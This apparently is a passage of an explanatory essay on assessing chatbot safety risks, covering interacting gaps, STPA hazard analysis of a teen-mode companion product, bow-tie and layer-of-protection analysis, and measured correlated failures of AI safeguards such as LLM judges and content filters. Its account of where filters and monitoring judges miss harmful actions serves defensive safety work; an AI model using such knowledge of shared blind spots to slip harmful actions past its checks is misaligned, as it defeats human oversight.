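|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps A and B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 20 | +14 | 1.7 |
| Gaps A and B, milder version | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 | +4 | 0.83 |
| Smoking and asbestos | 1.1 | 9.5 | 6.7 | 45 | +29.9 | 0.78 |
| Age errors and a loose adult mode | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.9 | +2.9 | 3.9 |
| Age errors and teen-mode failures | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3.9 | −0.1 | undefined |
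| Loss of two independent barriers | 10 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | +810 | 1 |

Age errors and a loose adult mode are the clearest example of gaps that are harmful only in combination. If adult mode were as strict as teen mode, it would not matter which mode a teenager was in, and there would be 1,000 exposures a week. If the age check made no errors, no teenagers would be placed in adult mode, and there would again be 1,000. With both gaps there are 3,900, so the interaction accounts for all 2,900 additional exposures.

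Age errors and teen-mode failures overlap instead. With a perfect teen mode, age errors would cause 3,000 exposures. With a perfect age check, teen-mode failures would cause 1,000. These add up to 4,000, but having both gaps causes only 3,900 exposures, because teen mode can't fail for a teenager who isn't in it. The ratio is undefined because a product with neither gap would have no exposures.

The table's last row returns to barriers placed one after another. If two barriers each miss 10% of harmful requests independently, 10 requests in 1,000 get past both, 100 get through if either barrier is missing, and all 1,000 get through if both are missing. The multiplicative ratio is one because the effects of independent barriers multiply. If the barriers' failures have a correlation of 0.1, 19 requests get past both and the ratio rises to 1.9. Losing one barrier then multiplies the number of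 successful requests by about 5, and losing both multiplies it by about 53. A test that removed only one barrier at a time would understate the importance of the pair.

### Choosing a scale

The additive scale is usually better for deciding what to repair because it shows how many people each repair would help. At the 1986 rates, removing asbestos from the homes of 1,000 smokers would prevent 35.5 cases of lung cancer, while removing it from the homes of 1,000 non-smokers would prevent 5.6. Asbestos multiplies a non-smoker's risk by 6.1 and a smoker's by only 4.7, so a health department that relied on relative risk would wrongly start with the non-smokers' homes.

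The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued that researchers should judge biological interaction by whether the combined effect departs from the sum of the separate effects. *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity* (Thompson and Zhao, 2020) reports that by 2007 the STROBE reporting guidelines described a consensus that the additive scale suits public health and clinical decisions better. Practice lagged behind that consensus. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies in leading epidemiology journals, of which 61% assessed interaction but only one reported an additive measure.

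One reason is that standard statistical software produces the multiplicative measure automatically. There is also some evidence that relative effects vary less between studies than absolute effects, though differences in statistical power may partly explain this. For a chatbot, a multiplicative measure is the natural way to check whether successive barriers fail independently.

Rothman also proposed measures that give the interaction's share of the harm. For gaps A and B, this share is 14 ÷ 20, or 70%. Another of his measures, the relative excess risk due to interaction, divides the additive contrast by the background rate, which helps when a company publishes only relative figures. It reliably gives the direction of the interaction, but assessors should not use its size to compare products, because if two products have the same number of extra cases per 1,000 users, the one with the lower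 background rate will have the higher relative excess.

The additive scale sometimes shows whether some people come to harm only when both gaps are present. Of the 20 users in 1,000 harmed with both gaps, gap A alone would have harmed at most 3, and gap B alone at most 4. At least 13 would therefore have been safe with either gap alone, so repairing either one would be enough to protect them. This reasoning holds only if the rates reflect real effects of the gaps, and it does not explain how the harm comes about. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* cautions that neither scale points to a particular biological mechanism.

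Ordinary usage data may not show whether one feature changes the effect of another. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that works differently in people with different hair colours. The cause may be a gene associated with hair colour, in which case dyeing someone's hair would not change how the drug works. Similarly, a company might find that streaks do more harm to teenagers in adult mode than to those in teen mode. Adult mode may be responsible, or the teenagers who lie about their age may be more vulnerable to begin with. If the company has measured the effect of streaks properly, the finding still identifies a group for whom removing streaks would help most, but it doesn't show that moving those teenagers into teen mode would make streaks less harmful. To learn that, the company would need to vary both streaks and the mode, or account for the differences between the teenagers in some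 other way.

The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of gaps. Four gaps have 16 possible combinations, including six pairs. Three gaps can interact even when every pair looks harmless, as in the invented example of ChatGPT's reward signals, where the model's behaviour changed only when all three new signals were present. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* extends the additive measure to more than two causes.

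### Uncertain inputs, hidden groups and missing data

Multiplying rates also multiplies the errors in them. The estimate of 3,000 weekly exposures in adult mode comes from an age error of 10%, a request rate of 5% and a supply rate of 60%. If the true values could be 5% to 20%, 2.5% to 10% and 45% to 75% respectively, weekly exposures could be anywhere from about 560 to 15,000.

All three inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes together, so this range is probably too wide. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a better method, Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each input from a range of plausible values, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to show how often each outcome occurs. Bad inputs will still produce bad results, and the simulation will understate the uncertainty if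 the same mistaken belief affected several inputs. Touzet and colleagues suggest using Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each event depends on others, to include such dependencies in the calculation.

An average can also hide a group at much higher risk. In the example product, 0.39% of all teenagers are exposed each week, but the rate is 0.1% in teen mode and 3% in adult mode. The product would pass a limit of 0.5% for all teenagers, even though those in adult mode face thirty times the risk of those in teen mode. Assessors can set a separate limit for the most exposed group. This doesn't require precise data. In a scheme that Touzet and colleagues take from the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, plausible upper bounds for such groups come before any best estimate.

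Rare failures may not occur in testing at all, which leaves nothing to average. If testers send 10,000 requests and see no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 50,000 requests a week, that rate would mean about 15 exposures a week. When there isn't enough data from tests and past incidents to estimate a rate, Touzet and colleagues recommend asking several experts through a formal procedure, with training to help them judge probabilities accurately. Such estimates are useful for comparing risks, but multiplying several of them can give a result that looks far more precise than it is.

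Very small results deserve particular suspicion. If three barriers each miss one request in 1,000 and are independent, they should all fail together once in a billion requests. But if there is a 1% chance that the assessor is wrong about independence, and the joint failure rate in that case is one in 10,000, the overall probability of failure is about one in a million. That is a thousand times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the barriers are not independent.

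An assessor can also leave out a whole route to harm. The weekly calculation started with requests from teenagers, so it omitted restricted content that adults post to the same feed. Suppose a million adults use the product, 5% of them ask for such content, and adult mode supplies it in 60% of cases. If they post 1% of the 30,000 outputs and each post gets 1,000 views, the posts get 300,000 views in total. If teenagers account for a tenth of those views, that adds 30,000 exposures a week, nearly eight times the 3,900 in the original calculation. Neither a better age check on requests nor a stricter teen mode for replies would prevent these exposures.

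## STPA: finding unsafe interactions before they cause harm

Better estimates of the age error would not have revealed that the weekly calculation left out the adult posts, because a calculation includes only the routes to harm that someone has thought of. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for finding routes to harm on paper, preferably before anyone has built the product. Analysts list the commands that people and software give one another and work out when each would be dangerous.

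### Safety as a control problem

Older methods mostly explain an accident as a chain of failures, which engineers try to break by making parts more reliable or adding barriers. Leveson and Thomas count Reason's Swiss cheese model among these chain models. STPA is based on a different model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as keeping the whole system within limits called constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A broken part can violate a constraint, but so can working parts acting together.

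Leveson and Thomas give an example from the car ferries of Washington State. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Parked cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived. An inspector who tested the device, the cars and the ferries separately would have found no faults.

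### Losses and hazards

The first step is to decide which losses to prevent. A loss is any outcome the people concerned find unacceptable, such as an injury or a leak of private information. Three losses are enough for the example product: a child is harmed psychologically or physically, other people see private or humiliating material about someone, or adults lose their privacy or the use of a lawful service.

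A hazard is a state of the system that, under bad enough conditions, leads to a loss. Designers can control hazards more fully than losses. A chemical plant can't control the wind, but it can control whether toxic gas escapes. Similarly, a chatbot company can't control how a lonely fourteen-year-old reacts to a sexual story, but it can control whether the product gives her one. The example product has four main hazards:

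- It gives a minor adult content.
- It makes someone's private material public.
- It keeps a minor talking when she wants or needs to stop.
- It treats an adult as a child.

"The age predictor is wrong" is a cause of a hazard, so it does not belong on this list. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming a component this early makes analysts overlook other causes. Here they might overlook the feed, which can show adult content to a teenager even when the predictor has classified them correctly. The handbook also advises keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving out the word "unsafe", because it doesn't describe what is wrong.

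Analysts invert a hazard to get a constraint, such as "the product must not give minors adult content". They can add another constraint for when prevention fails, such as "if a minor receives adult content, the product must detect this and limit the harm".

### The control structure

In the second step, the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. A controller is a person, an organisation or a piece of software that gives commands, and feedback is the information that comes back to it. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. A downward arrow means only that a controller can give a command, which may not be obeyed. Each controller chooses its commands using a process model, a representation of the thing it controls that may be wrong.

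Suppose the example product also lets parents link their accounts to their children's. In words, its control structure looks like this, with the most authority at the top:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Growth targets, safety targets, approval of releases | Usage figures, incident reports |
| Policy team | Rules for teen mode, the filter and the feed | Test results, complaints |
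| Age predictor | Places an account in teen mode or adult mode | Declared birth date, topics, times of use |
| Content filter | Passes or blocks a reply or post | The text, the account's mode |
| Recommender | Shows a post to more or fewer people | Views, reactions |
| Model, playing a companion | Replies, streaks, notifications | The user's messages, the earlier conversation |
| Parent | Sets hours of use, talks to the child | Alerts from teen mode |
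| Teenager | Writes, shares, leaves | Replies, streak count, reactions to posts |

The feedback column shows several gaps before the third step. A girl may tell her companion that she is thirteen, but the age predictor doesn't receive her messages. The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of ChatGPT showed a similar gap. Parents' alerts come only from teen mode, so a mother whose daughter is in adult mode gets none and may assume that nothing is wrong. Usage figures rise when a child can't stop talking to the companion, and management may see this hazard as success.

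### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that, in a particular context, leads to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas list four ways this can happen, and say the list is provably complete. A controller may fail to give a needed command, give one that is wrong or out of place, give one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue one for too long or stop it too soon. Analysts check every command in the diagram for all four, so they depend less on imagination.

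For the example product, the results include the following:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The age predictor does not place an account in teen mode when the user is under 18 | A minor gets adult content | The predictor must place every minor's account in teen mode |
| Given wrongly | The age predictor places an account in teen mode when the user is an adult | An adult is treated as a child | The predictor must leave adults in adult mode |
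| Given wrongly | The recommender shows a post to strangers when it contains a child's private conversation | Private material becomes public | The recommender must not promote such posts |
| Mistimed | The age predictor places a minor's account in teen mode more than a day after she has stated her age | A minor gets adult content | The switch must follow within a day |
| Wrong duration | A companion continues a conversation after a minor has said goodbye | A minor stays too long | A companion must let a minor leave at the first goodbye |

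The context in each row describes the true situation, such as "when the user is under 18". The fourth step covers why the predictor might mistake that user for an adult. The designers have to choose and defend the one-day limit. OpenAI, which allows up to two weeks, has in effect chosen a much longer limit.

Leveson and Thomas require analysts to keep an unsafe control action on the list even when a safeguard exists, because in the worst case the safeguard fails too. This rule would have stopped the content team and the age team from each relying on the other's control.

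The constraints can also conflict. With any given predictor, a cut-off that catches more minors also puts more adults in teen mode. STPA reveals this conflict, but the company still has to decide where to set the cut-off.

### A loss scenario that crosses three features

The fourth step is to explain how an unsafe control action could come about, or how a correct command could fail to take effect. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, a workshop given by MIT and Google, sort the explanations into four classes. Applied to a thirteen-year-old who remains in adult mode, they are:

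- **Controller:** the predictor receives good evidence of her age but gives too much weight to her declared birth date.
- **Feedback:** the evidence never arrives, because nothing passes on what she tells her companion.
- **Command path:** the predictor orders the switch to teen mode, but a fault keeps the order from reaching the companion feature.
- **Controlled process:** the order arrives, but the companion continues its romantic story because the adult scenes are still in the conversation.

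A more accurate predictor would not help if its order got lost or had no effect on the companion.

A full loss scenario connects such causes to a loss. Suppose a thirteen-year-old signs up with a birth year that would make her nineteen. Her account is new, so the age predictor has little evidence and leaves her in adult mode. A companion character begins a romantic story with her, and its streak brings her back every day. When she has been away, the character sends notifications, often at eleven at night, and she answers them. The predictor treats late-night use as a sign of adulthood, so answering the notifications makes her look older.

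In the second week, she tells the companion her real age and the name of her school. The model works both into the story, but the predictor never receives them. She is proud of the story and shares an episode. The filter checks the post against the rules for adults and passes it. The post gets many reactions, so the recommender shows it to more people, including pupils at her school. By the time the predictor moves her to teen mode in the fifth week, her classmates have saved copies.

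Every part worked as specified. The predictor weighed its evidence as designed, the filter applied the rules for the account's mode, and the recommender promoted a popular post. Notification testers would have measured how many users came back and had no reason to look at the age predictor. Nobody knows whether late notifications would mislead a predictor like this, but the scenario gives testers something specific to check.

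| Constraint from the scenario | Test |
|---|---|
| A stated age under 18 must reach the age predictor within a day | Open accounts with adult birth dates, state an age of 13 to a companion, and check each account's mode the next day |
| Use prompted by a notification must not count as evidence of adulthood | Run matched accounts with and without late notifications, and compare when they enter teen mode |
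| The feed must not promote companion stories from accounts whose age is uncertain | Share the same story from new and well-established accounts, and compare how many people see it |
| A switch to teen mode must also hide earlier posts and clear the companion's story | Chat and post in adult mode, trigger the switch, and look for anything that remains |

### STPA on AI systems

Most published uses of STPA concern physical systems such as aircraft. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried it on three kinds of AI: a Dutch model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian program that learns to dose insulin, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. Their preparation ranged from one preliminary meeting and a published paper for the sepsis model to eight interviews and a 15-person workshop for the image generators. They drew nine control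 diagrams in all.

The four steps carried over with some changes, which the researchers set out in a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). PHASE widens the list of losses to include social harms, such as a loss of privacy or creative diversity. It also lets a component change its place in the hierarchy. The doctor is in charge when acting on the sepsis warning is optional, but if the hospital requires it, the software in effect controls the doctor. PHASE also covers systems whose abilities grow through retraining or wider use until the old safeguards no longer fit. *RL-STPA* (2026) similarly reinterprets the steps for systems that learn by trial and error.

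In the sepsis case, an audit that tested only the model might find its accuracy acceptable, yet a baby could still die if a doctor misread an imperfect warning or trusted it too much. According to Rismani and colleagues, PHASE can trace such a harm to several causes, bring in social factors, show who can prevent the harm, and keep track of new hazards as the system changes. They drew these conclusions by reflecting on analyses that the lead author carried out and then checked against the literature and with experts. This evidence shows that STPA can work for AI, but not that it finds more than another method would.

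*Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025) applies STPA, for the US defence department, to chatbots that look up documents before answering. Charnetzki and Pomales found that even experts struggle to list hazards from scratch, so they prepared six standard scenarios for teams to adapt. In their example, a fictional business intelligence system, they rated only one scenario, a poor answer that nobody notices, high for both technical risk and impact. Two other scenarios are users who can't correct a bad answer and users who rely on the system too much or too little. The only tests they list for these two involve people using the whole system, and testing the model alone would miss both problems.

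Everyday products have had less attention. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) analysed a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, using GPT-4o for much of the drafting. The analysis covered 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and the researchers merged the hazards into 50. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. One hazard the researchers said they would not otherwise have anticipated was that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions.

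They then chose three hazards: poor personalisation, the lack of a monitoring dashboard, and the lack of a way to withdraw consent. They designed a dashboard, applied the later steps of STPA to it, and found that nothing ensured anyone would look at it. This is a useful result, since an unwatched dashboard offers little protection. But the choice of hazards is odd from a safety point of view, because sending hikers out in dangerous conditions was not among the three.

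### How well language models perform STPA

Early results with language models were poor. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), two human analysts judged a model's work on a simple water heater. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that less than half of the model's output was correct. They also report that *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), which tested ChatGPT with differing amounts of expert help, found the results unreliable without human intervention.

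Raeisdanaei and colleagues got much better scores from GPT-4o by giving it the whole control diagram of an aircraft's braking system. Reviewers rated 39 of its 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of its 50 loss scenarios as correct and useful. The second score is too generous because it includes all 22 scenarios linked to hazards that the handbook had borrowed from other systems. One of the published examples concerns a satellite that fails to collect scientific data. The braking system example also came from the handbook, which GPT-4o may have seen in training.

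Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out complete analyses without help. Both produced a lot of text quickly, but they did not apply systems thinking or build on their own earlier answers. This is a serious weakness in STPA because each step depends on the one before.

Newer tools supply the missing structure in software. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, 2026) built one that creates a blank entry for every controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The language model has to fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. The tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. But the model also drafts the control structure, so any command it leaves out there never gets an entry.

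Tetteh and colleagues also ran STPA on the tool itself and derived eight rules for governing it, such as logging every call to a model. When the tool analysed its own design, it recovered all eight rules with a strong pair of models and three with a weaker pair, so the quality of the analysis depends heavily on the model. Models have improved a lot since 2025, so the older scores probably understate what current models can do. A safety team would still need to check for omissions as well as errors.

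### Google's experience

The most detailed public account of STPA on large software services comes from Google. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), an article for the computing association USENIX, describes a program that reduces a service's quota of computing resources when the service appears not to need them. In 2021, the program received a usage figure that was far too low for one critical service, and calculated a quota well below what the service was using. The program delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it never notified anyone, and the reduction caused a significant outage when it took effect.

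The program handled the number it received as its designers intended. Engineers had focused on how it calculated quotas and paid less attention to where its information came from. The delay failed for the same reason parental alerts fail in adult mode: no warning reached the person who could have acted. Because the outage did happen, this example is better for showing how STPA explains an accident than for showing how it prevents one.

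Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that STPA analyses of some of Google's most complex systems took engineer-weeks each and found hundreds of scenarios before they caused outages. Thomas and colleagues describe a case in which 26 hours of engineers' work uncovered seven critical flaws in a design Google had already approved. They say this prevented an outage for every user in a region. Google has now applied STPA and a related method for investigating accidents to dozens of critical internal systems, according to Klein, Barroso and Holthaus's *STPA for Software Workshop*.

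These accounts come from people who promote STPA, and Thomas helped develop it. Nobody can observe an outage that didn't happen, and the reports do not compare similar systems with and without STPA. Thomas and colleagues also mention that STPA several times identified critical flaws weeks before they led to major outages. This supports their claim that STPA finds real problems, but finding these flaws did not prevent the outages.

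### Objections and replies

STPA takes a lot of work. Raeisdanaei and colleagues say a small system with 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Their figures imply that scenarios grow in proportion to commands, with up to 16 for each, although they describe the growth as potentially exponential. The example product's table has about 17 commands, so it could produce about 270 scenarios. Analysts can reduce the number of scenarios by grouping components. A typical diagram at Google has 10 to 15 boxes, but Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, describes one with only four that made missing feedback immediately obvious.

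Learning STPA may be a bigger obstacle than applying it. Holthaus reports that Google's first three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of those registered attended. Most attendees liked it but did not go on to try STPA on their own systems. Google is responding with recorded lessons and templates, and its *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* describes efforts to make the method more practical for commercial software. A small chatbot company without an expert to guide it would probably find it even harder to start.

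The quality of an analysis also depends on its diagram. Leveson and Thomas argue that mistakes about who controls whom rarely matter, because an error missed in the third step usually turns up in the fourth. Their argument works for a mislabelled arrow but not for a component missing from the diagram. For example, X's risk reports left out Grok, and a diagram with the same omission would have contained no command to edit a photo. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts with different backgrounds compare their results. They also admit that commands and feedback are a poor way to describe social influence, such as classmates daring one another to get a chatbot to undress someone in a photo.

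STPA deliberately leaves out probabilities and considers the worst case. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail at random in the way that probability calculations require. This argument is weaker for chatbots, because their replies usually involve some randomness and testers can measure their filters' miss rates. A company choosing between a better age predictor and a stricter filter needs those rates. STPA can still identify the routes to harm that the calculation should cover. For example, an analyst who asked when the recommender's command to show a post would be unsafe should have thought of adult posts reaching teenagers.

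A long list of results is hard to rank without probabilities. Leveson and Thomas recommend ranking the losses, since every result traces back to at least one of them. This barely helps in the example product, because most results lead to the same loss, harm to a child. Charnetzki and Pomales's ratings for technical risk and impact separate the items better but rely on judgement. Analysts could also start with causes that appear in many scenarios, such as the missing path from the companion to the age predictor, and use bow-tie diagrams to examine the barriers against the worst hazards.

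Comparisons with other methods favour STPA, but the evidence comes largely from its supporters. Leveson and Thomas say that in every evaluation, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. In some cases, the analysts did not know that an accident had already happened, and only STPA found its cause. Such blind tests are much better evidence than a longer list of scenarios, many of which may be unimportant, but Leveson and Thomas's handbook gives no details of the tests.

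Rismani and colleagues used image generators to compare STPA with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which examines how each part could fail and what would follow. They found STPA more structured and better at revealing hazards that arise from how a company develops a system and builds it into a product. An FMEA of the example product would also list the age predictor's errors, but it would be less likely to find that late notifications make a child look older, because no part has failed in that case. A fairer comparison would give the same chatbot to independent teams using different methods and count how many of each team's scenarios testers could reproduce.

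## Bow-tie analysis and the limits of layered barriers

STPA can identify hundreds of ways a product might hurt someone, but it doesn't count the barriers against each one. Bow-tie analysis does, using a diagram with one unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and the barriers in between. A manager can read the diagram in a few minutes, which is most of its appeal. But such a simple picture can also mislead, because five barriers in a row look safe on paper even when all five depend on the same guess about a user's age.

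### How a bow-tie joins two trees

Touzet and colleagues describe a bow-tie as a fault tree and an event tree joined at a critical event. The fault tree works backwards from the event to its causes. It connects causes with AND where all of them must occur, and with OR where any one is enough. The event tree works forwards from the event, splitting at each safeguard into a branch where it works and a branch where it fails, until every branch ends in an outcome.

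Most bow-ties leave out this logic and show only the paths and the barriers. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) sets out the usual steps. An organisation chooses the event, lists its causes, and adds the controls that would stop each cause from leading to it. It then lists the consequences and the controls that would limit them. More careful versions also record the conditions that could make a control fail, called escalation factors, and the safeguards against them.

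The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) and the Energy Institute, which publish joint guidance for the chemical and oil industries, count something as a barrier only if it can by itself stop the sequence of events leading to an accident. An active barrier also needs three parts: one that detects the problem, one that decides what to do, and one that acts. A smoke alarm in an empty building is therefore not a barrier, because nobody is there to decide or act.

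### A bow-tie for the example product

Let the central event be that a teenager receives sexual or self-harm content. Suppose the classifier that the output filter shares with the feed check also triggers crisis lines and alerts to parents. A first attempt at the left side might look like this:

| Cause | Preventive barrier | What weakens it | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teenager asks for it | Age check puts her account in teen mode | False birth date, new account | Age signal |
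| | Model refuses under the teen rules | Account in adult mode | Age signal |
| | Output filter blocks the reply at its teen setting | Account in adult mode, unfamiliar wording | Age signal, classifier |
| A companion drifts into it over a long conversation | Output filter blocks the reply at its teen setting | Account in adult mode, unfamiliar wording | Age signal, classifier |
| | Teen mode suggests a break | She ignores it | Age signal |
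| | Product clears the conversation overnight | Companion's memory restores the story | Neither |
| An adult posts it to the public feed | Feed check labels the post as adult | Unfamiliar wording | Classifier |
| | Recommender hides labelled posts from teen accounts | Account in adult mode, missing label | Age signal, classifier |
| | Moderator reviews posts that spread fast | Backlog | Neither |

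The right side starts once she has received the content:

| Consequence | Mitigating barrier | What weakens it | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her distress grows, or she hurts herself | Product shows a crisis line | Unfamiliar wording | Classifier |
| | Parent gets an alert | No linked parent, account in adult mode | Age signal, classifier |
| She comes back for more every night | Teen mode stops late notifications | Account in adult mode | Age signal |
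| | Parent's time limit closes the app | No linked parent, account in adult mode | Age signal |
| She shares it and her classmates see it | Feed check labels the post as adult | Unfamiliar wording | Classifier |
| | Recommender hides labelled posts from teen accounts | Classmates' accounts in adult mode, missing label | Age signal, classifier |
| | Moderator removes the post | Classmates have saved copies | Neither |

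An ordinary bow-tie has no "depends on" column. Without it, the drawing shows sixteen barriers, with two or three on every path. Four of them (the output filter, the feed check, the recommender and the moderator) appear twice, so only twelve are distinct. If the product takes the girl for an adult, nine of the sixteen boxes weaken or switch off for her at once. If the content is also worded in a way the classifier doesn't recognise, only the overnight clearing and the moderator remain.

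A full fault tree would have revealed that one mistake can open a path the drawing shows with three barriers. Engineers search the tree for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the event. When a teenager asks for a sexual story, one such set is the model failing to refuse and the filter missing the reply. Another is the age error alone, because adult mode will usually write the story.

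### Which boxes count as separate barriers

Chemical engineers use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to decide which barriers to count. An analyst takes one cause and one consequence, estimates how often the cause arises, and multiplies that frequency by the failure probability of each layer that qualifies. The company then compares the result with the risk it is willing to tolerate. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, the method grew out of companies' own practice, and CCPS published a book on it in 2001, after a 1997 workshop led to agreement that one was needed.

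AIChE's *LOPA* explains that a layer must pass three tests to qualify. It must be effective, meaning that it prevents the consequence when it works as designed. It must be independent of the initiating event and of the components of other layers. And it must be auditable, so that someone can check that it works.

The left side of the example product's bow-tie shrinks under these tests:

- **A teenager asks.** The age check stops nothing by itself. The model's teen rules and the filter's teen setting both need it, so they share a component and count as one layer.
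- **A companion drifts.** She can ignore a suggested break, and overnight clearing can't stop a drift that happens in one evening. Only the filter counts.
- **An adult posts.** The feed check detects and the recommender acts, so together they make one barrier. The moderator is independent of both but arrives after many people have seen the post.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on CERN's experiments, points out that a barrier may be fully independent and still reduce risk too little because it acts too late. This applies to the moderator. The nine boxes therefore amount to three layers, one per path, plus some late help from the moderator.

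Crediting too many layers can change a decision. For the 50,000 requests in the weekly calculation, an analyst who treats the age check (10% error) and teen mode (2% failure) as two independent layers will predict 50,000 × 0.1 × 0.02, or 100 exposures. The correct figure was 3,900, because teens the age check misses get adult mode, which is much looser. If the company tolerates 500 exposures a week, it would approve the product based on the analyst's estimate, even though actual exposures are nearly eight times the limit.

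Independence from the initiating event is easier to overlook. Suppose a fifth of teenagers give a false adult birth date, and the age check, which uses that date as evidence, misses 45% of them but only 1.25% of the others. The check still misses only 10% of teenagers overall, but as a barrier against the cause "a teenager lied about her age", it fails almost half the time. Primatech, a consultancy, warns that a safeguard can qualify in one scenario and not in another, and that people often get this wrong.

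AI safeguards can also fall short on the effectiveness test. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that two widely used content filters, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items respectively. The study included kinds of content outside the filters' documented coverage, so they may do better on the content they were built to catch. But a filter that misses half of the harmful content it receives only halves the risk, even if it is fully independent of the other barriers.

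LOPA assesses one path at a time, so it doesn't penalise barriers for sharing a component across paths. In the example product, the surviving layer on all three paths depends on the age signal. Sharing a component doesn't change the average number of exposures, since exposures from separate paths add up, but it does change who gets them. The misclassified girl gets both the story from the model and the adult posts in her feed. Some shared causes won't appear in any box. JPT's *Advanced Process Safety Barrier Management*, written for the oil industry, lists organisational deficiencies among them. For example, one overstretched safety team could leave every barrier in the table poorly maintained.

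### Whether AI safeguards fail together

There are now some measurements of what a layer is worth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", which was nearly true until recently.

The most direct results come from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested safeguards for AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf and might delete a database or leak a password. The test set had 1,119 proposed actions, and a safeguard should have blocked 560 of them. One safeguard was a fixed list of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text, and the others were four language models acting as judges.

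| Pair of safeguards | Missed alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule list and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When one judge missed a dangerous action, the other missed it about half the time. The rule list and the judge failed almost independently. Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would give the same protection. If an action counts as missed unless a safeguard stopped it outright, two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rule list with one judge to 1.9 to 2.1.

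A safeguard's own score was a poor guide to what it added. By the same strict count, adding a fourth judge to a panel of three caught between 0 and 13 actions that the panel had missed, while adding the rule list caught between 17 and 28. A list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions when used alone, still caught two or three of the actions that each panel had missed. When Yang extended the main rule list, its own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the extra rules caught nothing that the panels had missed.

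These numbers somewhat overstate the rule list's performance, because its developers had patched it after seeing some of the test cases. On another group's test set, where every safeguard missed most cases, the misses in the pairs of rules and judges were midway between independent and completely overlapping. Nobody in the study was trying to get past the safeguards, and Yang warns against treating the results as evidence of protection from someone who is.

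It is also unclear why the judges fail together. Some actions may be hard for any judge, and Yang estimates that this explains between 32% and 62% of the overlap, depending on how one measures difficulty. The joint miss rate matters to an assessor whatever the reason, but a designer needs to know the reason, because buying a judge from another company won't help with cases that are hard for every judge.

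Studies of language models that grade other models' answers point the same way. They often convert a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones, using the average correlation ρ between their errors:

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, which would almost never have happened if their errors had been independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Variety does help a little, since errors in *SynthAVE* (2026) had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges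 from different families. Its 21 judges were equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones, though the panel still outperformed each of its members.

Better models may not solve this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. This shows that models share misconceptions, but it does not directly show how often two filters miss the same thing, because the comparison covers only questions that both models got wrong.

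Results about voting also don't carry over directly to barriers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, less than the 90.5% of the best model alone. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and in a row of barriers one success is enough to block something harmful. Any barrier can also block something harmless, though, so each added barrier brings more false alarms.

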